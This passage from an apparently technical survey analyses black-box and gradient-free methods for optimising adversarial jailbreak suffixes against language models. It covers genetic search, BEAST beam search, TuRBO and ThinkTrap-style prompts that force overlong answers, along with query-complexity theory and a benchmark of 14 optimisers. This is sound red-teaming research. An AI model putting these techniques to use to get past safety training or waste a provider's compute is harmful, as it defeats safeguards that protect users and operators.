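The second result doesn't mean that the gradient was useless, because the original GCG lacked the position trick. If the 30% refers to the number of queries, the random version needed about 1.4 times as many as the gradient version with the same trick, a modest increase for a search that doesn't need the weights. The trick plausibly works because some tokens in a suffix raise the loss, and almost any replacement for them lowers it. Trying one random swap per position can find such tokens with few queries.

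RAL, a similar method that other researchers developed at about the same time, replaces the gradient in PAL with random numbers. The query-only version of GCQ also worked well against two moderation classifiers, which return scores for a text instead of a written answer.

### Genetic search

A genetic algorithm keeps a whole population of suffixes and combines them. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, start with strings of random tokens and give each one a fitness score, a number that is higher for better suffixes. The algorithm then creates the next generation in four ways:

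- Selection picks parents at random, with better odds for fitter suffixes.
- Crossover joins a piece of one parent to a piece of another.
- Mutation replaces a randomly chosen token.
- Elitism copies the best suffixes into the next generation unchanged, so that the algorithm can't lose them by accident.

Crossover, the step that local search lacks, might turn "root table under seven" and "quiet garden near lamp" into "root table near lamp". This is useful if the halves of a good suffix work more or less independently, because the algorithm can then combine improvements it found separately. If the effect of each word depends on all the others, crossover is just a large random change.

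The fitness score can be any number, including the negative of the loss. AutoDAN starts from handwritten jailbreaks and uses the usual loss on a target string. Lapid and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only the model's written answers, so they used a separate embedding model to turn the answer and the desired answer into vectors. The fitness is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Resembling the desired text is a much looser goal than making an exact string likely.

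The goal was to find one suffix that would work on many requests, so the search scored each suffix on 50 randomly chosen ones. With 100 generations and populations of 10, 20 or 30, this took 50,000, 100,000 or 150,000 queries. Most of these queries came from the repeated scoring, since even the largest run had only 3,000 suffixes to score, 30 in each generation. The random choice of requests also adds noise, because a mediocre suffix can do well on an easy set of 50.

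The approach is still in use. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) also applies a genetic algorithm to a universal suffix and starts from randomly chosen tokens.

### Beam search over likely next tokens

The methods described so far start with a complete suffix and edit it. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEAST, which builds the suffix from left to right and never goes back to change a token. BEAST uses the target model's predictions to choose which tokens to try.

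1. Given the request, the model predicts the next token. The algorithm samples 15 different tokens from this prediction and starts 15 suffixes with them.
2. For each of the 15 suffixes, the model again predicts the next token, and the algorithm samples 15 continuations. That makes 225 candidates.
3. The algorithm measures the loss of all 225 and keeps the 15 lowest.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the suffixes are long enough, then returns the best one it has seen.

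A 20-token suffix takes 19 rounds of 225 candidates, or 4,275 loss evaluations, about a sixtieth as many as a full GCG run. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding prompts that activate chosen features inside a model, describes BEAST and notes that one forward pass both scores a candidate and supplies the predictions for its next token.

Likely tokens don't necessarily lower the loss. Sampling from the model's predictions mainly keeps the suffix readable, and choosing among the 225 candidates is what lowers the loss. Sadasivan and colleagues treat the number of samples as an adjustable setting. A larger number gives the search more options and raises the success rate, but it also takes longer and lets in less natural words.

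On Vicuna-7B, BEAST succeeded on 66% of 100 requests with ten seconds of computing per request, 89% within a minute, and 98% within 2.65 minutes. The best competing method reached 46% in a minute. Sadasivan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrases. This check can greatly overstate how often a model complied, so the comparison of speeds is more informative than the percentages.

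When Ben-Tov and Sharif plotted loss against computation, the loss for the beam searches dropped quickly but then levelled off. BEAST stops when the suffix reaches its full length, and it does not go back to replace a poor early token, even if it later becomes clear that another would have been better.

BEAST also needs more access than most loss-only methods, because it samples from the target model's predictions in the middle of the prompt. AdvDecoding, a related method in Ben-Tov and Sharif's collection, gets candidate next tokens from a separate small model and needs only the loss from the target.

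### Searching a continuous space

Many gradient-free optimisation methods were designed for continuous variables. To use them on text, an attacker can search over vectors of real numbers and convert each vector to text to send to the model.

*Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Chao and colleagues, 2023) uses token embeddings to search from loss values alone. The optimiser proposes a vector for each position, and the algorithm replaces each vector with the allowed token whose embedding is nearest. The model responds to the resulting prompt, and the optimiser receives the loss of that response. The embeddings can come from any model, since they only need to place related tokens close together.

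The arrangement lets the search learn about prompts it hasn't tried. If a prompt with "boat" in it does well, a nearby token such as "ship" is a sensible next guess. In a search over bare token numbers, a good result for one token gives no hint about any other. However, small changes to a vector often lead back to the same token, so the loss doesn't change.

Maus and colleagues compared two optimisers. Square Attack, originally a method for fooling image classifiers, changes a random tenth of the numbers in a vector, tries several new values and keeps the best result. It doesn't try to predict the loss. TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to all the losses measured so far. It uses the model to predict the loss of untried vectors and estimate how uncertain each prediction is, then tests vectors that look either promising or informative.

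Such predictions become unreliable in large spaces, and even four tokens with 768 numbers each make 3,072 dimensions. TuRBO therefore searches only inside a box around the best point so far. The box doubles in width after a run of improvements and halves after a run of failures. If it becomes too small, the search starts again elsewhere.

Most of the experiments used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Each search could try up to 5,000 prompts to find a four-token prompt that produces images of a given kind of object, and the loss came from an image classifier. TuRBO found a prompt for which the classifier put most of five images in the right class for 18.5% of the 400 kinds of object tested, and Square Attack did so for 1.5%. These rates are low, given that both methods were allowed to use the object's name, which would have been the simplest solution.

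In a harder test, the optimised words came before a fixed phrase such as "a picture of a mountain", and the search could not use words related to the goal. With up to 10,000 prompts per search, TuRBO succeeded in 25.0% of cases for narrow classes and 37.3% for broader ones, while Square Attack never succeeded. Both optimisers received the same kind of feedback, so TuRBO's higher success rate suggests that a model of past losses can partly compensate for the lack of gradients. Maus and colleagues also applied TuRBO to a Vicuna model with 13 billion parameters, where a few added words often made the output about ten times less predictable to another language model.

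More recent methods search a much smaller space. ThinkTrap, from 2025, looks for prompts that make a model write extremely long answers, which waste the provider's computing power. It searches over only 20 numbers. A fixed random matrix turns them into a vector for each of 15 tokens, and the algorithm looks up the nearest token to each vector. The optimiser, CMA-ES, keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the search space. In each round it draws 12 points from the distribution, tests the corresponding prompts, and shifts the distribution towards the points that gave the longest answers. The attacker can score each prompt by counting the tokens in the answer, so ThinkTrap doesn't need a loss from the model.

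A random matrix contains no information about language, so the resulting prompts are gibberish. In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026) replaced the matrix with a diffusion language model, which is trained to turn random noise into text. The same noise always produces the same text under fixed settings, so CMA-ES can search over the noise as it searched over the 20 numbers. The new space is larger, with 240 dimensions, but almost every point in it produces something like an English sentence.

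Al-Lawati and colleagues gave both versions a budget of 300,000 generated tokens on each of three open reasoning models, enough for 13 to 40 rounds, or a few hundred prompts. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average answer grew from 842 to 1,043 tokens with the diffusion model and from 721 to 812 with the random matrix. On Qwen3-14B, the random matrix produced the larger increase, and on Phi-4-reasoning the answers became shorter with both. The diffusion model therefore didn't make the search clearly more efficient. Answers were longer with it partly because they started out longer.

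It did make the prompts far more natural. Median perplexity per character, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, fell from 20–28 to 4.3–5.4. The diffusion model added only 3–11% to the total computation.

The same replacement worked in RareTrap, which estimates how often random prompts cause answers of at least 20,000 tokens. RareTrap tests 1,000 prompts, keeps the 10% with the longest answers as seeds for the next 1,000, and repeats this up to four times. With the diffusion model, it found such prompts for nine of ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A perplexity filter that wrongly blocked 1% of real users' prompts caught all of the prompts from the random matrix and 68% of those from the diffusion model.

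## What does optimisation theory say about losing the gradient?

The searches described so far try whole suffixes and keep the ones that lower the loss. Most of the theory of zeroth-order search instead covers methods that use loss values to estimate the gradient and then follow the estimate downhill. This theory quantifies how much less efficient search becomes without the gradient, but the result depends on assumptions that prompts only partly satisfy.

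### Estimating a gradient from loss values

Suppose for now that the attacker can submit any embedding vectors to the model, including vectors that match no token. To find the slope of the loss in a direction v, the attacker measures the loss at the current point x, moves a small distance δ along v, and measures it again:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)\cdot v \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\delta v)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{\delta}.$$

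This is the method of finite differences. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, "grey" is at (1, 0), where the loss is 6.91 and the gradient is (0.5, −1). With δ = 0.01, a step along the first axis raises the loss to 6.915, and a step along the second lowers it to 6.90. Dividing these changes by 0.01 recovers 0.5 and −1. A smaller δ makes the estimate more accurate in principle, but noise and rounding errors then make up more of the measured change.

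Estimating a gradient by finite differences takes d + 1 queries in d dimensions. A suffix of 20 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers, has 81,920 dimensions, so one gradient takes 81,921 queries. An attacker with the weights gets the same gradient from one forward and one backward pass. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) make the same calculation for an image classifier in *Prior Convictions* and get 268,204 queries.

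A cheaper method is to measure the slope in only a few random directions. Shamir (2015), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback*, analyses the estimator

$$\hat g = \frac{d}{2\delta}\big(\mathcal{L}(x+\delta u)-\mathcal{L}(x-\delta u)\big)\,u,$$

where u is a random vector of length 1. In the example, take u = (0.6, 0.8). The slope along u is 0.5 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.5, so the estimate is 2 × (−0.5) × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.6, −0.8). The second number is roughly right, but the first has the wrong sign. Other directions give other errors, and for a small δ the average over all directions is almost exactly the true gradient. The factor d is there because a random direction picks up only a small part of the gradient.

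### How accurate is the estimate?

The usual measure of accuracy is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Scale the true gradient to length 1 and call it g. The attacker picks q random directions u₁, …, u_q, all of length 1 and perpendicular to each other, and measures the slopes s_j = g·u_j. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, show that the best direction the attacker can compute from these slopes is that of

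$$\hat g = \sum_{j=1}^{q} s_j u_j.$$

This is the projection of g onto the directions tried. Both g·ĝ and the squared length of ĝ equal the sum of the s_j², so

$$\cos^2(g,\hat g) = \frac{(g\cdot\hat g)^2}{\|\hat g\|^2} = \sum_{j=1}^{q} s_j^2.$$

Now add more perpendicular directions until there are d of them. By Pythagoras' theorem, all d squared slopes add up to the squared length of g, which is 1. The directions are random, so no slope is larger than any other on average, and each s_j² averages 1/d. The q squared slopes that the attacker measured therefore add up to q/d on average:

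$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2(g,\hat g)] = \frac{q}{d}.$$

For the suffix with 81,920 dimensions, the ratio of queries to dimensions is 500/81,920 ≈ 0.0061 with 500 queries, not counting the one at the starting point. The cosine is then typically about 0.08, an angle of 85.5 degrees. Raising it to 0.5 would take about 20,500 queries.

The squared cosine also determines how much progress a step makes. For a smooth loss whose curvature is at most L, a step of the right length along the estimate is guaranteed to lower the loss by at least

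$$\frac{\cos^2(g,\hat g)\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2}{2L}.$$

With 500 queries, the guaranteed progress is therefore about 0.6% of what the exact gradient would give. The attacker can't improve on this by dividing the queries differently, because doubling the queries per step doubles the progress per step but halves the number of steps. For smooth convex losses, Cheng and colleagues put the number of queries needed at roughly d times the number of gradient steps.

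### Bounds for convex losses

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a search that keeps going downhill reaches the lowest value. Most known bounds assume convexity and a limit on how steep the loss can be.

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, studied losses that are averages over many random cases. At each step, the method draws one case and receives either the gradient or one or two loss values for it. To get within ε of the lowest possible average loss in d dimensions, a method that sees the gradient needs on the order of 1/ε² steps. With two loss values for the same case (two-point feedback), it needs about d/ε², and no algorithm can do much better. With one value per case (one-point feedback), it needs at least on the order of d²/ε². For the 81,920-dimensional suffix, losing the gradient would multiply the number of steps by about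 82,000 with two-point feedback and by at least 6.7 billion with one-point feedback, ignoring constants.

One-point feedback is so much worse because the attacker can't subtract one loss from another. A one-point estimate multiplies the whole loss by d/δ, rather than just the change in the loss. In the two-number example, the estimate has length 2 × 6.905/0.01 = 1,381, while the true gradient has length 1.12. Estimates from opposite directions almost cancel, so the average is still right, but it takes an enormous number of them to get close to it. With a second measurement, the attacker can subtract the roughly 6.9 that both losses share. Duchi and colleagues show that measuring m differences per step reduces the penalty from d to d/m. For linear losses, however, one-point feedback is generally not much worse than two-point feedback.

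Subtraction helps this much only if both measurements contain the same noise. A model's interface may instead add new noise to every query. In the GPT-3.5 experiments by Hayase and colleagues, this noise had a standard deviation of 0.068. The small step in the direction (0.6, 0.8) changes the loss by 0.005, about a fourteenth of that standard deviation.

In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) proved that with independent noise of this kind, the error after T queries can't shrink faster than √(d/T). This holds even for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. With noisy gradients, the error for such losses shrinks like 1/T. To cut the error to a tenth, a gradient method needs ten times as many steps, while a loss-only method needs at least a hundred times as many queries. In *On the Complexity of Bandit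 and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Shamir (2012) showed that the number of queries must also grow at least with the square of the dimension, even for simple quadratic losses.

An attacker who learns only which of two points has the lower loss does not do much worse than one who sees noisy loss values. Jamieson and colleagues designed an algorithm that uses only such comparisons, each of which may be wrong. Its error shrinks with the number of queries, T, at the same rate as that of the best methods that use noisy loss values.

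Even without noise, losing the gradient increases the number of queries needed. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) shows that algorithms that make no random choices and receive exact loss values need on the order of d² queries, up to logarithmic factors, to get within about 1/√d of the minimum. They need on the order of d when each query also returns a gradient. The earlier lower bound for loss values alone was only on the order of d. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, found the proof, and Kerger verified the new bound with the proof checker Lean. If the problem also contains n yes/no variables, the number of queries grows by a factor of 2ⁿ, which is about a million for 20 variables.

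These factors don't apply directly to prompts. Li and colleagues describe the space of suffixes as neither smooth nor convex, so a search can get stuck at a suffix that no small change improves, even if much better ones exist elsewhere. For non-convex losses, theorists usually aim for a weaker goal. *On Complexity of Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods* (2025), for example, counts the function evaluations needed to reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero, though the loss there can still be high.

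The lower bounds are also worst-case results. They show that some loss in the class is hard to minimise, but a real model's loss on a real request may be much easier. An attacker can exploit that if they know something about the loss before the search begins.

### Beating the limit with prior knowledge

Ilyas and colleagues used such knowledge to attack image classifiers. Their attacker can submit any image and see the classifier's loss on it, but not the gradient. The attacker tries to raise the loss on the correct label until the classifier misclassifies the image, while changing the image only slightly.

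Even a poor gradient estimate can help fool an image classifier. In one test, the researchers moved every pixel value up or down by the same small amount. They used the sign of the true gradient for a random 20% of the values and random signs for the rest, so about 60% of all signs were right. This single step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

The best existing attack, NES (natural evolution strategies), averaged slope estimates from random directions. Ilyas and colleagues proved that when there are far fewer queries than dimensions, NES gives almost the same result as least squares, which picks the shortest vector that fits all the measured slopes. In this situation, least squares has the smallest error of any estimator that fits the measurements exactly. NES therefore seems close to the best possible if the gradient is completely unknown and arbitrary, as the proof assumes,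 but image gradients are partly predictable in two ways.

First, the gradient changes little from one step of an attack to the next. Successive gradients typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the previous estimate is a good starting point for the new one. Ilyas and colleagues call this a time-dependent prior. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. The attacker can therefore estimate one number per colour for each tile of k by k pixels, which reduces the number of dimensions by a factor of k².

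Their algorithm keeps a running guess v at the gradient and updates it with two queries per step:

1. It draws a random direction u and forms two new guesses, v + δu and v − δu.
2. It moves the image slightly along each guess and measures the two losses.
3. It shifts v towards the guess that gave the higher loss, by an amount that depends on the difference.
4. It moves the image itself a small step along v, and keeps v for the next round.

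This is a bandit algorithm whose options are guesses at the gradient. To use the second prior, it stores v as one number per tile and colour.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the attacks on 10,000 images with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the results on the Inception v3 classifier when the attacks could change each pixel value only slightly.

| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries per success | Average queries on images that NES solved |
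|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit with time prior | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandit with time and tile priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

The time prior alone doesn't lower the average in the third column because the attack also succeeds on harder images, which take more queries. On the images that NES solved, both priors together cut queries by a factor of 2.5. When the limit applied to the total change in the image instead, the factor was 2.9, and the failure rate fell from 34.4% to 15.5%.

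Cheng and colleagues give a formula for the value of a prior. If the squared cosine between the prior direction and the true gradient is D, then adding q random directions gives an average squared cosine of

$$D + \frac{q}{d-1}(1-D).$$

This is never worse than q/d, although it takes one extra query to measure the slope along the prior. For the 81,920-dimensional suffix, a prior with a cosine of just 0.3 has D = 0.09, so it contributes as much as about 7,400 random directions. Together with 500 random directions, it gives a squared cosine of about 0.096, nearly 16 times as high as without the prior.

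Smoothness can also serve as a prior. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) uses Bayesian optimisation, as TuRBO does. Its statistical model assumes that nearby points have similar losses, so it can estimate the gradient and the uncertainty of that estimate. GRAPE first uses a few queries to reduce this uncertainty, then moves in the direction with the largest expected drop in loss, given that the loss drops.

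An earlier method, MPD, picks the direction most likely to lower the loss. It ranks a direction with an expected slope of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 equally with one that has an expected slope of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have a 97.7% chance of lowering the loss, but the expected drop is ten times as large in the first.

On small images of handwritten digits, GRAPE needed an average of 216 queries to fool a classifier, compared with 827 for MPD and 719 for the next best method. When its first stage used random queries, GRAPE needed 371, so most of the improvement over MPD came from the new way of choosing a direction.

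All the attacks in the paper were on images. Suwandi and Yin also tested GRAPE on prompts, but the task was to find the best of 5,014 ready-made prompts for solving maths problems. GRAPE proposes a point in embedding space, which the algorithm has to replace with the nearest prompt on the list, and this limits how much a step can achieve. GRAPE finished 3.8 log units ahead of the next best method, though this figure is hard to interpret. The prompts' scores come from a test with 500 questions, so two different scores should normally be at least 0.002 apart, or −6.2 on a natural-log scale. The reported averages are below −10, probably because many runs found the best prompt.

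### What are the equivalent priors for text?

The time prior works for images because each step changes the image only slightly. A token swap replaces a whole embedding, so there is less reason to expect the gradient to stay the same. The closest counterpart in prompt search is the momentum that MAC adds to GCG, which helped only slightly on single requests. However, MAC has the exact gradient at every step, so its result is little evidence of how much an old estimate would help an attacker who has no gradient.

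The tile prior has no direct counterpart in text, because neighbouring words in a suffix aren't usually alike. But words with related meanings usually have similar embeddings, and the search by Maus and colleagues relies on this. ThinkTrap reduces the number of dimensions much more than tiles do, but it uses a random matrix instead of knowledge about language.

Most priors for text come from other models or from people. A surrogate model can filter candidates before the attacker tries them on the target model, and *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's exact gradients with predicted ones. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) lists handwritten templates and suggestions from an attacking language model as the usual substitutes for gradients, and presents an attack that uses neither.

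For text, even the true gradient is a kind of prior. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) compares using a token gradient to predict the effect of a swap with using a substitute model's gradient to attack an unknown image classifier. In both cases, the attacker uses the exact gradient of one problem as an approximation for another.

### No queries between tokens

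An attacker who can submit only text can't move 1% of the way from "grey" to "garden"; the smallest possible change is to replace one token with another. This rules out finite differences in embedding space, and therefore all the estimators above.

An attacker with the weights can compute the loss at points between tokens, but still has to round the result to a string, which introduces error. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) attributes the success of PGD, one of the relaxations described earlier, to careful control of that error. So discreteness makes the gradient less useful as well as harder to estimate, and the factor of d from the continuous theory no longer measures what an attacker loses without the gradient.

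How much lacking the gradient hurts the attacker depends on the structure of the loss function. Three invented loss functions illustrate the range, again with 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

In a separable loss, each token adds an amount that depends only on the token and its position. If swapping "grey" for "root" lowers the loss by 1.11 and swapping "table" for "garden" lowers it by 0.71, both swaps together lower it by 1.82. The attacker can therefore measure the starting suffix and the 639,980 suffixes that differ from it by one token, then pick the best token for every position. This finds the best of 10⁹⁰ suffixes in about 640,000 evaluations, only 2.5 times as many as a full GCG run. The gradient may not help at all here, because the amounts need not be related to the tokens' embeddings.

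In a linear loss, each token adds an amount that is a linear function of its embedding. The first-order estimate is exact, so a single gradient gives the effect of every swap and the attacker can choose all 20 tokens at once. An attacker who knows the embeddings but not the gradient has to determine 81,920 slopes, which takes 81,921 well-chosen queries, the same number as finite differences. An attacker who doesn't know the embeddings can still treat the loss as separable and use 640,000 queries.

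The third loss works like a password check. One string has a low loss, and all the others have the same high loss. If the loss is also flat around every wrong string, the gradient there is zero and adds no information to the loss value. Both attackers can then only guess, and on average they try half of the 10⁹⁰ strings.

Real prompt losses lie between these cases. Swaps interact, so the best token for one position depends on the others, and 640,000 evaluations aren't guaranteed to find the best suffix. But a partly successful suffix usually has a lower loss, unlike a partly correct password. The attacker also needs only a suffix that works, not the best one. The random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues found such suffixes in runs of at most 10,000 iterations, less than 2% of the evaluations for the separable loss.

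## How much does the gradient help at equal cost?

An attacker without the gradient can still run GCG with random shortlists instead of gradient-chosen ones. How much this weakens the search depends on how well the token gradient predicts the effect of a swap.

### How accurate is the token gradient?

*ADAPT* describes a direct test on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The search was for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the model, not for jailbreaks. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal activations that tends to respond to one thing, such as text about magnets. The search tries to maximize the feature's activation, so the loss is the negative of that activation.

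For each of 50 features, the researchers took the most and the least successful of six GCG runs and revisited the prompts each run had passed through. They generated 64 new swaps from shortlists of the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, and recorded the rank of every swap that raised the activation. These swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks, so a token near the bottom of the shortlist was nearly as likely to help as one near the top. But the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, because the gradient occasionally ranked an unusually good swap highly.

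The even spread applies only within the shortlist, which holds the top 1,024 of Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens, or 0.4%. When the researchers drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the better ranks contained more improvements. The gradient can therefore separate promising tokens from unpromising ones, but it ranks the promising ones poorly. That suits GCG, which gives every token on a shortlist the same chance of being picked.

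The gradient also misses some useful swaps. The researchers generated another 64 swaps from the model's predictions of likely tokens, without using the gradient. Many of the swaps that were improvements had top gradient ranks, but a second group ranked near the very bottom, where GCG would never have shortlisted them. Most of the tokens in this second group were punctuation and formatting, which the gradient consistently undervalued.

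These results may understate the gradient's value for jailbreaks. Some features respond to a single token, so the search gets little signal until it happens to find that token, as in the password example. The loss on a jailbreak's target string usually changes more gradually. Even on features, GCG did slightly better than BEAST, the gradient-free beam search, reaching the higher activation on 56.4% of 486 features. Its advantage was in the model's early layers, and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. The researchers mostly used each method's default settings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the gradient's effect.

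### Can a predicted gradient replace the real one?

If GCG can work with such a noisy guide, it may not need the exact gradient. Researchers at Spotify tested this in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. They skip the backward pass and estimate the gradient from the values that the model computes at an intermediate layer during the forward pass. If h stands for those values, the prediction is

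$$\hat g = A h + b,$$

where the matrix A and the vector b come from a regression on examples with known gradients. For one set of requests, the researchers collected 16,640 examples from GCG runs on 80 requests and from random variations of the suffixes in those runs.

An attacker without the weights can't use this method, because it needs the model's internal values for every prediction and thousands of backward passes to train the predictor. It is relevant here as a test of how accurate the gradient has to be. The rest of GCG stays the same and still chooses between candidates by their exact loss.

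The researchers ran both versions for 25 steps on requests from two standard benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. They also tried a single random suffix per request, with no search. The table gives the success rates.

| Model and requests | Random suffix | GCG, exact gradient | GCG, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 5.9% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
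| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 8.1% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

The differences between the two versions of GCG are within the margin of error. On a newer model, Qwen3-4B, both nearly always failed, with success rates of 5.0% and 4.4% on HarmBench and zero on JailbreakBench.

The predictions may be accurate enough to produce good shortlists, or almost any shortlist may work. Comparing against random suffixes can't show which is true, because those suffixes involve no search. The study lacks a control that runs GCG with random shortlists and exact losses, and the researchers note that their random baseline doesn't do this.

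In another experiment, the attack used the gradient to change the embeddings directly, in ten small steps, instead of using it to make a shortlist. It never had to convert the embeddings back to real tokens. With exact gradients, this attack succeeded on 72.1% of the HarmBench requests that Qwen2.5-3B had initially refused, but with predicted gradients it succeeded on only 18.7%. The researchers suspect that errors in the predicted gradients add up from step to step. GCG is partly protected from this because it measures the loss of every candidate before accepting one.

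A more accurate gradient doesn't always make a better attack. In a test with a single large step, a predictor with an average cosine similarity of 0.39 to the true gradient succeeded on 12.6% of requests, while one with a similarity of 0.33 succeeded on 20.7%. The exact gradient succeeded on only 6.1%. The gradient gives the steepest direction only at the starting point, so it can be a poor guide for a large step.

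GCG reportedly ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast with predicted gradients. The backward pass normally accounts for less than 1% of GCG's computation, so most of the speed-up must have come from something else, such as a smaller batch or the way the software handles memory.

*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) avoids the backward pass in a different way. It uses small transformers trained on artificial sequences, each generated by a hidden random rule. The method samples from the model once to find out which rules the model has learned to expect, estimates a gradient from those samples, and then optimises the prompt without running the model again. It clearly beat GCG in some tests and did equally well or worse in others. The method depends on the simple structure of these models, so it isn't yet an alternative for a real language model.

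### What is a noisy shortlist worth?

An idealised calculation shows roughly how much the gradient could help. It assumes that the loss changes from all possible swaps follow a normal distribution, and that the gradient gives each swap a normally distributed score whose correlation with the true improvement is r. The scores are useless at r = 0 and perfect at r = 1. Scores and improvements are both measured in standard deviations from the average swap.

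GCG shortlists 256 of 32,000 tokens at each position, or the best 0.8%, and tests 512 of the shortlisted swaps. The average score in the top 0.8% of a normal distribution is 2.74. A swap's expected improvement is r times its score, so the average shortlisted swap is better than the average of all swaps by 2.74r. The shortlisted swaps still vary almost as much as swaps in general, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.91r²). The best of 512 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.04 standard deviations above the mean. The best swap that GCG finds in one step is therefore, on average, about

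$$2.74\,r + 3.04\sqrt{1-0.91\,r^2}$$

standard deviations better than an average swap.

For r = 0.1 this comes to 3.30. Random sampling reaches 3.04 with 512 evaluations and needs about 1,250 to reach 3.30, or 2.4 times as many. For r = 0.3 the best swap is at 3.74, and random sampling needs about 6,400 evaluations to match it, or 12 times as many. So a gradient that explains just 1% of the variation in the loss (r² = 0.01) does as well as random sampling with more than twice as many evaluations. The factor rises quickly with r because exceptional swaps are so rare in a normal distribution that each further improvement takes far more random draws than the one before.

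These factors apply to the total computation almost unchanged, because the gradient adds so little to the cost of a step.

Real loss changes are unlikely to follow a normal distribution. Late in a search, most swaps raise the loss a lot, and the few that lower it usually do so only slightly. A single correlation may also understate the gradient's value, because the experiment on Gemma suggests that the gradient is better for finding exceptional swaps than for ranking the rest.

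The calculation also uses GCG's batch size of 512 for random search, which may not suit that method. The best of 32 random swaps is on average 2.07 standard deviations better than the mean, compared with 3.04 for the best of 512. Sixteen steps with 32 candidates each evaluate as many candidates as one step with 512. If the average swap left the loss unchanged and the distribution of loss changes stayed the same from step to step, the sixteen small steps would lower the loss about 11 times as much as the one large step.

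That advantage shrinks as the suffix improves and good swaps become rarer. Suppose the average swap raises the loss by two standard deviations, so that only about 2% of swaps lower it. The best of 32 swaps lowers the loss by 0.07 standard deviations, and the best of 512 lowers it by 1.04. The two batch sizes therefore make about the same progress per evaluation, and if good swaps are even rarer, the larger batch does better. A fair comparison has to account for batch size as well as the gradient.

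### Fourteen optimisers with the same amount of computation

Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the largest of these comparisons. They tested 14 search algorithms on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters, using 15 harmful requests and three random seeds per request, for a total of 180 runs per algorithm. Every run used the same kind of loss, started from a random 20-token suffix, and could use at most 3 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOPs), roughly the compute used by one original GCG run.

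For each combination of model, request and seed, the researchers ranked the algorithms from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss they reached, then averaged the ranks. The table shows the results for four of the algorithms, with an estimate of how many steps each could take using the compute of 500 GCG steps, assuming one forward pass per candidate.

| Algorithm | Shortlist | Candidates per step | Steps for the same computation | Mean rank |
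|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient | 128 | about 2,000 | about 3 |
| MAC | Gradient with momentum | 256 | about 1,000 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | 512 | 500 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | Random | 32 | about 8,000 | about 5 |

Some of these gaps could be due to chance. Ben-Tov and Sharif used a Nemenyi test, which compares every pair of algorithms at once. With k algorithms and N tasks, it counts two mean ranks as different if the gap is larger than

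$$\text{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

Here k = 14, N = 180, and q is about 3.35 at the 5% significance level, so the critical difference is 1.48. GCG and RAL are about half a rank apart, well below that. RAL, the best algorithm that used no gradient, did about as well as GCG, the standard attack with full access to the weights.

PAL and RAL are about two ranks apart, which is more than the critical difference. RAL is PAL without the gradient, so this is the benchmark's best evidence that the gradient helps. But the comparison isn't clean, because PAL tested 128 candidates per step and RAL tested 32. Such settings can matter a lot. PAL and GCG both use the exact gradient of the target model, but PAL beat GCG by roughly one and a half ranks with a quarter of the candidates per step and slightly different sampling. With the same batch size, the gap between PAL and RAL could be smaller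 or larger. Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly kept the settings from the original papers and left tuning each algorithm separately to future work.

The test also treats all 180 tasks as independent, although each request appears three times per model with different seeds. If it counted only the 60 combinations of model and request, the critical difference would be 2.56, and a gap of two ranks would no longer be significant. Ranks also don't show how far apart the losses were, so an algorithm can rank below another on most tasks because of tiny differences in loss.

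HotFlip came last, significantly behind every other algorithm. It uses the gradient but doesn't measure the losses of its candidates, while RAL measures the losses but doesn't use the gradient. In this benchmark, an attacker limited to one of the two would have done far better with the losses.

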